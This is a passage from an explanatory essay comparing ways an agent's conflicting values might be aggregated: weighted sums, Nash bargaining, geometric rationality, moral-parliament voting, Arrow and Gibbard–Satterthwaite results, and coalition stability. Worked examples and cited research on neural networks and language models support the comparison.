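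A party can also break the deal later, once it learns that it will get nothing more. Ngo compares this to a marriage in which each partner handles some of the decisions. Their choices may clash if they haven't had time to talk. It would be more efficient for one partner to decide everything while giving the other's interests their agreed weight, but the other would have no guarantee that this would continue. Both may therefore prefer to keep some power, even if this is less efficient.

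A commenter suggested that two AI systems could solve the problem of trust by jointly building a successor, checking its code and handing over all their resources to it. Ngo answered that this works if the successor's code contains an explicit utility function, but not if the successor is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Even with readable code, a party could change its own goals beforehand to get a better deal, for example by making itself truly furious about missing out on cake.

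Defenders of weighted sums are right if the parties share their beliefs, know each other's utilities, can build any policy they like and can bind themselves to it. Under those conditions, a merged agent that maximizes no weighted sum leaves one party worse off than necessary without benefiting the other. Ngo is right that these conditions are demanding. If the parties can only use procedures that each has reason to follow honestly, the best of these may not be Pareto-optimal among all possible procedures, and the argument for a weighted sum no longer applies. However, his examples don't show that agents with unequal power or private information can do better than a weighted sum if they make a binding agreement.

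Both sides also assume parties with preferences of their own. If training sets the strength of each influence in a network and no part reports its utilities, there may be no part that could lie or break a promise. But then the Pareto argument would not apply either, because parts without preferences have nothing to gain. The sums of logits in a transformer also don't show that it maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, since logits score outputs rather than the outcomes they lead to.

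### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires shared probabilities. Economists have proved that without them, a merged agent generally can't both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximize expected utility with a single set of beliefs, as Peitler and Schlag note.

Critch worked out what a Pareto-optimal policy looks like instead. It judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and after every observation it sets

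new weight ∝ old weight × probability the party gave to that observation,

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The rule follows from the Pareto argument. The best policy maximizes a weighted sum of what each party expects in advance. If a party considers rain unlikely, what happens after rain contributes little to its expected utility, so a good policy gives that party less after rain and more after dry weather.

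Suppose the work and rest values start with equal weights, and work gives rain a probability of 0.8 while rest gives it 0.4. If it rains, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the new weights are 2/3 for work and 1/3 for rest. If it doesn't rain, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the new weights are 1/4 and 3/4.

| | Weights for work and rest | Hours with square-root utilities |
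|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2/3 and 1/3 | 8 and 2 |
| Dry | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 and 9 |

This arrangement is in effect a bet on the weather. The weather itself affects neither value's utility, but both values expect to gain from the arrangement. A fixed split of 5 hours each gives each value a utility of √5, or 2.24. Under the bet, the work value expects 0.8 × √8 + 0.2 × √1 = 2.46 by its own forecast, and the rest value expects 0.4 × √2 + 0.6 × √9 = 2.37 by its own.

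Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that fixed weights can't always match such a bet. A robot has to divide a cake that is either red or green. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. If Alice gets a red cake and Bob a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With fixed weights that sum to one, Bob gets the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, Alice gets it if her weight is above 2/3, and they share it in between, for 20 each. (Exactly at 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two options, but no way of choosing between them gives both parties 27.)

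The shift in weights looks like Bayesian updating, but it changes whose goals the agent serves as well as what it believes. Critch speculates that a person who approximately followed this rule might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question. But a value's success at predicting the weather isn't evidence that work is more worthwhile than rest. The shift can also become extreme. If one value gave rain twice the probability that the other did each day, ten rainy days in a row would move the odds between their weights from 1:1 to 1,024:1.

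Ngo thinks the result suggests that parties bargaining over how to decide would end up with something like a prediction market, in which accurate forecasters gain influence. The result does link accuracy to influence, but a party can still gain by misreporting its forecast. In the rain example, the work value could claim a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8. It would then get 7.5 hours after rain and 2 in dry weather, raising its expected utility from 2.46 to 2.48 under its true forecast. Critch lists truthful reporting of beliefs and utilities among the problems he leaves unsolved.

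He and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Otherwise, a party might revise its forecast after learning the other's, or offer some of its weight in exchange for information. The party that loses a bet must also remain willing to keep the agreement, which is easier for a committee that can commit in advance. Shards that use the same world model would make the same forecasts, so their weights would never shift in this way. Modules that each see only part of the situation, like those in Pac-Boy, could disagree, but the Pac-Boy modules have no agreement that makes their influence depend on their forecasts.

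## Nash bargaining between values

A weighted sum takes no account of what each party would get without a deal, and it leaves the weights open. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that starts from the disagreement point in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). For two parties, it picks the outcome that maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. Neither party may end up below its disagreement point.

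Suppose the values for work and rest have to divide 10 hours, and each value's utility is the number of hours it gets. The Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains over having no agreement. If neither would get any time without an agreement, the solution is an even split, which gives 5 × 5 = 25, while a split of 6 and 4 gives 24. If work would get 2 hours without an agreement and rest would get none, the solution is 6 hours for work and 4 for rest, which gives (6 − 2) × 4 = 16, while an even split gives (5 − 2) × 5 = 15. In both cases, each value gets the hours it would have had without an agreement plus half of the remaining hours.

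### Nash's four axioms

Nash proved that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state in plain words:

- Scale invariance: rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change the outcome.
- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: parties in the same position get the same utility.
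- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the rule would not have picked changes nothing. (This is not the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, despite the name.)

The units don't affect the split because the rule multiplies. Making all of rest's utilities ten times larger makes every product ten times larger, so the same split still has the highest product. Adding a constant to all of rest's utilities doesn't change the split either, because the constant cancels when the disagreement utility is subtracted. Unlike in a weighted sum, overstating rest's utilities in these ways therefore doesn't get it more time. Misreporting its disagreement point still could. If that point were reported as 4 hours when rest would really have none without an agreement, rest would get 7 hours instead of 5.

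The uniqueness proof also relies on rescaling. *Bargaining Solutions* (2026), a set of lecture notes, starts by rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and Nash's outcome is (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because mixing a little of it into (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The proof then adds every other outcome whose utilities sum to 2 or less. The parties are in the same position in this larger problem, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require the solution to be (1, 1). By the fourth axiom, (1, 1) remains the solution when the added outcomes are removed.

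The fourth axiom is open to doubt. Suppose work can use at most 5 hours. Nash's rule still gives each value 5, because the limit removes only options that were not the solution. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different solution from different axioms, giving each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Work could have gained 5 hours and rest 10, so work gets 3 hours 20 minutes and rest gets 6 hours 40 minutes.

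A network that only adds up scores could also follow Nash's rule. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the rule picks the plan with the highest value of

log(*u*₁ − *d*₁) + log(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

If each part of an agent bid the logarithm of its own gain from a plan, and the agent chose the plan with the highest total bid, it would choose Nash's solution without any part responding to another. Choices that match Nash's solution are therefore not enough to show that an agent's parts bargain.

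### What happens if values don't agree

If the housemates don't agree, they can take the bus, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for values inside one agent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, met the same difficulty in applying Nash's rule to moral theories that one person finds plausible. They point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor, with no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. The candidates they consider for this outcome include doing nothing, the worst available result for each theory, and following a theory picked at random.

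Suppose work is the stronger value, with a 70% chance of winning a random draw. Nash's rule then gives these results for the 10 hours.

| Without an agreement | Work and rest would have | Nash's rule gives them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wastes the time | 0 and 0 hours | 5 and 5 hours |
| The agent does nothing, which counts as rest | 0 and 10 hours | 0 and 10 hours |
| A random draw picks the value that decides | 7 and 3 hours on average | 7 and 3 hours |
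| The strongest value decides | 10 and 0 hours | 10 and 0 hours |

The values and the possible splits are the same in every row, so the disagreement point alone decides the outcome. Even "inaction" leads to opposite outcomes depending on whether idle time counts as rest. In the last three rows, the values can't gain anything by agreeing, so the rule returns what they already had. Diminishing returns would let them gain by agreeing, but the outcome would still depend on the disagreement point. With square-root utilities, the random draw leads to about 7.2 and 2.8 hours, while wasted time still leads to an even split.

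Nash's rule is easy to fit to an agent after the fact because different disagreement points can produce the same split. With linear utilities, a split of 7 and 3 hours between two values fits disagreement points of 4 and 0, 5 and 1, or 7 and 3. A claim that an agent's values follow Nash's rule therefore has little content unless researchers can identify the disagreement point independently of the split, for example by finding out what the agent does when it has no time to settle on a plan.

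Vartiainen (2006), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, avoids choosing a disagreement point by maximizing Nash's product over both the agreement and the reference point. In the 10-hour example, if wasting time is possible, this gives a reference point of 0 for each value and an even split. But the method defines the reference point this way regardless of what would really happen without a deal.

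An alternative to a deal also need not be a disagreement point. Suppose work could get 4 hours by walking away. Subtracting those 4 hours in Nash's formula would give work 7. But an even split already gives it 5, so a threat to leave for 4 isn't credible. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, credit a 1989 experimental paper with first arguing that such options should be treated as lower limits instead of being subtracted. On this view, an outside option of 4 hours changes nothing, and one of 6 hours raises work's share to exactly 6. If a value's behavior stays the same when its alternative improves, the alternative may still be worse than the deal.

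### Geometric rationality

Nash's rule can also justify a coin toss that no expected utility maximizer would strictly prefer. In the dispute over paperclips and staples, the toss raised each party's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, so each gained 0.2 and the product of their gains was 0.04. Handing one party the universe would leave the other worse off than fighting, so the rule excludes it.

In a 2022 series of essays on geometric rationality, AI researcher Scott Garrabrant based a theory of rational choice on products of this kind. A later explanation, *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, builds the theory from simpler pieces. A geometrically rational agent scores a plan by calculating its expected utility for each value, raising each result to the power of that value's weight, and multiplying these together. With equal weights, this ranks plans in the same order as Nash's product with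 every disagreement utility set to zero.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, though he thinks the same reasoning applies to one person's conflicting preferences. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. Suppose California is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and the other utilities are as follows.

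| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If the job in California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. When both options include an 80% chance of moving to California, they choose Atlanta as the fallback. This reversal violates the Independence axiom, but Garrabrant considers the reversal fair and so rejects the axiom. He argues that Bob already expects to benefit from California, so Alice should get her choice of Atlanta if the job falls through.

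The standard objection is that such an agent can regret its plan. Suppose the job falls through and the couple compare the cities again. Boston now has the higher product, so they would pay a small fee to switch from Atlanta. They end up in Boston without the money they spent on the fee, which is worse for both than planning on Boston from the start.

Garrabrant replies that the couple should keep to the plan, because its fairness depends on what Bob could have got as well as on what he did get. Keeping to it prevents the loss, but only if they can hold themselves to a plan they would reject if choosing afresh. Bob still prefers Boston when the time comes. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo describes Garrabrant's arguments as a significant influence on his own view, in which making such commitments binding is one of the main unsolved problems.

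Critics have also suggested ways to keep the axiom. Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might be better for both, though Garrabrant assumes that efficient compensation isn't possible. One could also treat "Atlanta after missing out on California" as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta" and give it its own utility. An ordinary expected utility maximizer could then make the couple's choices. But if outcomes can include any part of their history, the axiom would rule out almost no behavior.

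The theory also faces the problem of the disagreement point, because the zero on each utility scale takes its place. Adding 10 to all of Alice's utilities doesn't change her preferences between gambles. But the product is now 93.5 for the California plan with Atlanta and 96.8 for the one with Boston, so the couple plan on Boston. Anyone who multiplies utilities has to justify where each value's zero lies.

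### Bargaining between moral theories

The most detailed comparison of multiplying and adding values' gains inside one mind concerns moral uncertainty, where a person finds several moral theories plausible and must still act. A popular approach is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the theories' scores for that option, each weighted by the person's degree of belief in the theory. This sum requires a common scale for the theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead compare options by raising each theory's gain to the power of the person's belief in it and multiplying the results. Their rule needs no common scale, and it gives the same answer if the person splits a theory into two identical copies and divides the belief between them.

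Suppose Jane has to divide a donation. She is 60% confident in a theory on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% confident in one on which the reverse is true. If the two scales are comparable, she maximizes expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule, she splits the money 60 to 40 if the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory. Many people find such a split attractive. However, the rule ranks it equal to a weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one cause, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split would find the coin toss just as good.

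Their more serious objection concerns how one groups options into decisions. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or give it to local homeless people. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality, which score the combinations as follows.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
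| Help the homeless | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

If Jenny treats the two choices as one decision, and the disagreement point is −10 for each theory, letting two die and reducing extinction risk has by far the highest product of gains (19 × 19 = 361). This option follows each theory on the question that matters more to it. If she treats them as two separate decisions, Nash bargaining gives a fair coin toss for each, and each theory's expected score is 0 instead of 9. A weighted sum with equal weights gives the better answer either way, because the gain from each choice doesn't depend on the other.

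Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, so she should choose the compromise. This is a reasonable way to limit the grouping, but it makes the outcome depend on ability as well as values. If two agents had the same values but only one could plan both choices together, only that one would reach the compromise.

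Kaczmarek and colleagues also propose a different disagreement point, in which each theory controls a share of the person's resources proportional to her belief in it. Suppose a donor is evenly divided between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. Without an agreement, half her money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories assign some value to malaria nets, which score 3 on each if they receive all the money. Nash's rule therefore gives all the money to the nets, although neither theory ranks them first.

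Multiplication also limits the influence of theories that assign enormous stakes. A theory gains no influence by rating its preferred option a million times more important, because the rule ignores scale. But an extreme disagreement point can also reduce a theory's influence. Suppose one theory has 99% belief and another has 1%, and each assigns 1 to its preferred option and 0 to the other's. If disagreement is worth −200 to the first and 0 to the second, the rule picks the second theory's option. The first gains at least 200 from any agreement, so one more point hardly changes the product.

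Greaves notes in the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that the formula also gives almost no guidance if one theory values all outcomes equally. That theory can't gain from any agreement, so every product is zero. This would matter for context-dependent values, which often have no stake in a decision. An agent would have to leave such values out of the product, for example by giving them a weight of zero when they are inactive.

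In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the 2024 version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they judged it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. Both judgments are about how a person should choose, not whether any mind works this way.

### Nash's rule in training

In 2022, Navon and colleagues introduced Nash-MTL, which applies Nash's rule to training neural networks that learn several tasks with shared weights. Each task has its own gradient, and a change to the weights that helps one task may do little for another or may harm it. Nash-MTL treats the tasks as parties to a bargain. A task's utility is how much a small change to the weights would reduce its loss, and the disagreement point is leaving the weights as they are. Among all changes up to a fixed size,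 the method looks for the one with the highest product of utilities.

Suppose two tasks depend on different weights, and a step of length 1 could reduce the first task's loss by 10 or the second's by 1. Adding the gradients produces a step that reduces the losses by about 9.95 and 0.10, so the second task barely improves. Nash's rule produces a step that goes equally far in both directions and reduces the losses by about 7.07 and 0.71. Measuring the first loss in units ten times larger would change the step produced by adding the gradients but not the one produced by Nash's rule.

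The result is still a weighted sum of gradients, with each task's weight inversely proportional to its gain. But the method recalculates the weights as the gradients change, so engineers don't have to set them.

Nash-MTL avoids the usual difficulty with the disagreement point because its designers chose one. No task's gains can be misreported, because the training procedure calculates all the gradients. That procedure applies the bargaining rule from outside the network, so the network need not contain parts that represent each other or what would happen without an agreement.

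## Voting among values

Adding utilities requires a common scale, and Nash's product requires a disagreement point. A vote based on rankings needs neither. Rescaling a value's utilities doesn't change how it ranks the options, so it doesn't change its vote. Voting would therefore suit modular agents whose rewards come in units nobody can compare. It interests moral philosophers for a similar reason, because some moral theories rank options without measuring the gaps between them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to the analogy between such theories and voters.

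### Three values and a free evening

Suppose an agent has three equally strong values, for work, rest and company. One evening, it could write a report, go out to dinner or have an early night.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Report | Dinner | Early night |
| Rest | Early night | Report | Dinner |
| Company | Dinner | Early night | Report |

(Work ranks dinner second because a colleague will be there, and rest ranks the report second because the agent can write it on the sofa.)

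The report beats dinner by two votes to one, dinner beats the early night, and the early night beats the report. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no overall winner.

If the agent compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option it leaves until last always wins. If it compares the report and dinner first, for example, it ends up with an early night. In Pope's account of planning, values also influence which plans come to mind, so an agent that voted like this could behave differently on two evenings only because the plans occurred to it in a different order. An agent that adds up fixed scores can't have circular preferences, because each option has one total.

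### Arrow's theorem inside one agent

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of trouble is hard to avoid. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. The Pareto condition requires that if every voter ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too. Independence of irrelevant alternatives here means the overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two. Both conditions look harmless, but only a dictatorship satisfies both, meaning that one particular voter's strict preferences always prevail.

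His premises fit societies better than the parts of an agent. He requires the voting rule to handle every possible set of rankings, but training may give an agent values that disagree only in limited ways. Suppose the options are different numbers of working hours, and each value ranks one number highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it. Then majority voting among an odd number of equal values doesn't cycle, and the median top choice beats every other option.

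The voting rules in Arrow's theorem also use only rankings, while the parts of a network usually produce graded scores. Graded scores avoid the theorem only if they share a common scale, and voting was supposed to make a common scale unnecessary.

The Pareto condition can fail if a value's weight depends on the option under consideration. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a firefighting robot that must choose between a room with an unconscious patient and a room full of scarce insulin. The robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save, so they argue that utilitarianism should have less weight in judging that room. They prove that a broad class of rules with such weights violates the Pareto condition. For example, suppose one theory gives option A a score of 10 and option B a score of 8, while another gives A a 2 and B a 1. If the theories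 have equal weights for B but weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for A, then B scores 4.5 and A only 2.8, although both theories prefer A. Shards might behave this way if thinking about a plan changes which of them are active.

The independence condition is doubtful for a similar reason. A new option can activate a dormant value, as the sight of sweets does in the shopper, and that value may then affect the choice between the other options. Dictatorship is unfair to citizens, but an agent in which one value always prevailed might work well.

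### Can a part misreport?

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that strategic voting is just as hard to avoid. If a rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting its preferences.

Suppose an agent's values are work, with 40% of the votes, rest, with 35%, and company, with 25%, and the option with the most votes wins. If each value votes for its favorite option, the agent writes the report, which company ranks last. If company votes instead for its second choice, the early night, that option wins with 60% because rest also votes for it.

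A part can misreport only if it has a preference that differs from its vote. An attention head that adds 1 to a word's logit has no known preference behind that number, so the number can't be a misreport. A module that learns Q-values has its own reward, but like the robot's modules, it has an incentive to exaggerate only if training rewards it for getting its own way. It could learn to exaggerate without understanding the election, because reinforcement could strengthen whichever votes had worked.

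### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence, or degree of belief, in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Newberry and Ord favor proportional-chance voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Without the negotiation, this is a random ballot, in which the agent draws one vote and follows it, as in a linear pool.

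The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. Suppose work has 60% of the delegates and rest has 40%. Each side's delegates score their own favorite option at 10 and the other side's at 0, and both sides give 8 to a short stretch of work followed by an early night. If the option with the most votes wins, work's delegates get 10 and have no reason to negotiate. Under the lottery, if each side votes for its favorite, the expected score is 6 for work's delegates and 4 for rest's, so both sides do better by voting for the compromise. The lottery also determines what happens if they don't reach a deal, which Nash's rule leaves open.

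Newberry and Ord apply this to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that adds vertebrates, 10% in one that includes all animals, and 20% in one that bans pork. The theory she finds most plausible permits only the pie, but the linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate would object to it strongly. They reach this by judgment rather than calculation, and it depends on how strongly the delegates object, which a ranking doesn't show.

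Richard Ngo also favors random ballots for combining values. He argues that the prediction markets he proposes for beliefs wouldn't work for values, because values can't be checked against events. But he points out that random ballots reward extreme opening positions once voters can bargain. Suppose rest announces that it will vote for quitting the job, which scores −10 for work and 9 for rest. Without a deal, work now expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 instead of 6, so it would accept a plan worth only 3 to it, which it would have refused before. Carrying out the threat would reduce what rest expects from 4 to 3.6, so work should ignore the threat unless rest can commit to carrying it out.

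Lotteries also risk disaster. If a theory with 0.1% of the votes favors a catastrophic action, and the agent draws a new ballot at every step, it has about a 63% chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps. Newberry and Ord avoid this by supposing that the delegates expect a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. This works in a thought experiment, but parts of the agent that learned from experience would probably adapt to the real rule, and the majority would lose its reason to compromise.

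The parliament can still produce cycles when it considers one decision at a time. Deciding everything at once would solve this and let delegates trade votes across issues, but Newberry and Ord concede that it would be impossibly complex.

### Ethical theories and runaway trolleys

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tested two voting rules in agents that had to act on several ethical theories. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless someone diverts it toward one other person. The group ranged from 1 to 10 people. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while deontology (an ethics of duties and prohibitions) counted only harm the agent caused.

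In Nash voting, each theory had its own neural network and a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent weighted the votes by its credence in each theory and took the action with the highest total. Training rewarded each network for achieving results its theory favored. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, not to Nash's bargaining rule.

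In the basic problem, the theory with more credence always won, whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. Each network had learned to spend its whole budget on its preferred action, even when little was at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with the same budget, the stakes had some effect, because it made sense to save votes for a second problem that might matter more.

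Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley toward two people, or do nothing. Pushing was the best option under utilitarianism, and doing nothing was the best under deontology. Diverting the trolley was a reasonable compromise, but the agent never chose it, apart from minor artifacts. The agent did sometimes divert the trolley when the networks had been trained without information about which theory they would face, which suggests that tactical voting contributed to the failure.

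The second rule, variance voting, takes the choice of votes away from the theories. It calculates

vote = (Q-value of the action − average Q-value) / typical spread of the Q-values,

then weights the votes by credence and adds them up. The table applies a simplified version to this decision alone, with equal credences and ten people in the group.

| | Utilitarian score and vote | Deontological score and vote | Average vote |
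|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1, vote 0.83 | −4, vote −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2, vote 0.58 | −1, vote 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10, vote −1.41 | 0, vote 0.98 | −0.21 |

In the experiments too, an agent using variance voting diverted the trolley when the credences were similar, and its choices depended on the stakes. But variance voting violated independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the basic problem, which utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. It was never the best action under either theory, yet in many cases its presence changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

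The same simplified calculation shows why. Suppose five people are in danger and utilitarianism has 60% credence. With only two options, utilitarianism favors diverting the trolley with a strength of 1.2, and deontology opposes it with a strength of 0.8. Adding the doomsday option greatly widens the spread of the utilitarian scores, so the difference between one victim and five almost disappears after rescaling. Utilitarianism's strength falls to 0.02 and deontology's to 0.09, so deontology wins. Nash voting was immune to this problem. One could remove an action that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend this to more complex cases.

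Each variant was run only once, and Nash voting was often unstable, so the exact boundaries between choices are not very reliable. The failures, though, are easy to explain from the voting rules. The most useful result on whether parts of an agent can misreport their preferences is that small networks learned to vote tactically from their own rewards alone.

### Votes inside language models

More recent work has applied voting to the outputs of a single language model. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had models rank the possible answers to each question eight times. They combined the rankings in three ways. Instant-runoff voting eliminates weak answers in rounds. The Borda count gives an answer more points the higher it ranks, for example 3, 2 and 1. The third method gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third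 and so on.

Across six sets of questions, a small Llama model averaged 62.5% with ordinary majority voting and between 64.7% and 65.8% with the ranked methods. A small Qwen model improved from 60.1% to about 65%. Some of the gain may come from the prompts, which had the models assess all the candidates before ranking them. The votes come from repeated attempts by one model to find the right answer, so they reflect different predictions rather than different values.

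Personas can represent different values. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had panels of six language-model personas debate which patients should get scarce ventilators. One panel included a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, and the other replaced them with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser. Both panels chose a weighted lottery that ruled out taking ventilators from patients already using them. However, the four personas that sat on both panels ended up with different final positions, and different groups voted together, so their votes depended on the debate as well as their assigned views. Because Zohny assigned those views, the experiment doesn't show that a model has such factions without being told to play them.

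Voting can also enter through training. Developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of responses by fitting a score to each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that the standard method is closely related to a Borda count, since a response scores higher the more often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The people who compared the responses are the voters, and the model learns from the resulting scores.

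Voting over an agent's whole policy is also difficult because there are usually infinitely many policies to rank. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) solves this by measuring what fraction of the possible policies falls within a given part of each party's ranking. This makes it possible to use approval voting and the Borda count when parties have different reward functions.

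### Sums, products and votes compared

| | Scale it needs | Does it respect intensity? | Can a party game it? | Can it cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A common scale | Yes | Yes, by exaggerating | No, if the scale is fixed |
| Nash product | Each party's own scale and a disagreement point | Only relative to each party's own gains | Yes, for example by misreporting its disagreement point | No, if the disagreement point is fixed |
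| Majority vote on pairs | None, only rankings | No | Yes, by misreporting its ranking | Yes |
| Random ballot without bargaining | None, only favorites | No | No | Yes, in its odds |

A random ballot avoids the theorem on strategic voting because it uses chance, and each party does best by naming its true favorite. But in the free evening example, the ballot would favor the report over dinner, dinner over the early night, and the early night over the report, each by odds of 2 to 1.

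The column on intensity suggests a way to tell sums from votes inside a network. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies groups of agents that combine their preferences. If the rule uses the size of their rewards, doubling an agent's rewards doubles its contribution. If the rule uses only comparisons, the contribution stays bounded however large the rewards become. Researchers could test a network by amplifying one part's scores for several plans without changing their order. Under a sum, the plan that part scores highest should keep gaining on the others, while a vote on rankings should give the same result as before. The last step of a transformer adds contributions to logits, so a vote on rankings would need an earlier mechanism to turn graded scores into an order.

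## Coalitions: when parts do better together

Cooperative game theory studies the groups that parties would form if they could choose, whereas a voting rule takes its voters as given. Theorists call any such group a coalition, even one with a single member, and they usually judge an arrangement by whether anyone would want to leave it.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are looking for flats, and each cares only about who lives in the same one.

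| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | With Ben | With Cat | Alone | All three |
| Ben | With Cat | With Ann | Alone | All three |
| Cat | With Ann | With Ben | Alone | All three |

Ann, Ben and Cat would each rather live alone than have all three share, but any two of them would rather share than live alone. If Ann and Ben share, Ben would rather live with Cat, and Cat prefers Ben to living alone, so those two move in together. Cat then leaves Ben for Ann, and Ann leaves Cat for Ben, which returns them to the first arrangement.

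An arrangement is core stable if no group could make all its members better off by leaving to form its own coalition. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) uses three players with these preferences to show that a core-stable arrangement may not exist. One would exist if Cat preferred Ben to Ann, because Ben and Cat would then be each other's first choice and would stay together, while Ann lived alone.

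Games like this are called hedonic, because each player's satisfaction depends only on who else is in the same coalition. As *Generating Empirical Core Size Distributions of Hedonic Games* (2020) explains, players can't transfer their payoffs, so Ann can't keep Ben by paying more of the rent. Larger groups also don't necessarily do better in these games.

Woeginger also notes that a stable arrangement always exists when all players rank the groups by the same measure. The members of the highest-ranked group have no reason to leave it, and the same reasoning then applies to the remaining players. Parts of a network would meet this condition if they all ranked groups by how much each reduced the training loss. Their coalitions would be stable, but only because the parts shared the same ranking.

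### Shared benefit and joint effect

Researchers use "coalition" for two things in neural networks. A coalition by benefit is a group in which each member does better, by its own preferences, than it would alone. A coalition by effect is a group whose removal changes the output by an amount different from the sum of the changes caused by removing each member separately.

The two switches in the earlier lamp example have a joint effect, but neither benefits when the lamp lights. Conversely, two values could both benefit from a shared plan even if their contributions to its score simply add, as when the baby carries the juice to the adult. Removal experiments can therefore find coalitions by effect, but finding them by benefit also requires knowing what the members prefer and what they would get on their own.

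### When pooling benefits every member

Lee and colleagues propose a mathematical theory of coalitions based on benefit. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measure its welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. This representation draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to make their predictions come true. For example, an agent that likes cats would assign a high probability to seeing itself pet one.

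A member benefits from joining a coalition if its expected welfare is higher under the coalition's pooled distribution than under its own:

gain of A = Σ P(*o*) × log A(*o*) − Σ A(*o*) × log A(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

where A is the member's distribution and P is the pool. Suppose parts A and B both mostly choose water, but A sometimes chooses tea and B sometimes chooses coffee.

| | Tea | Coffee | Water | A's expected welfare |
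|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A alone | 30% | 0.1% | 69.9% | −0.618 |
| Part B alone | 0.1% | 30% | 69.9% | −2.324 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 2.4% | 2.4% | 95.3% | −0.533 |
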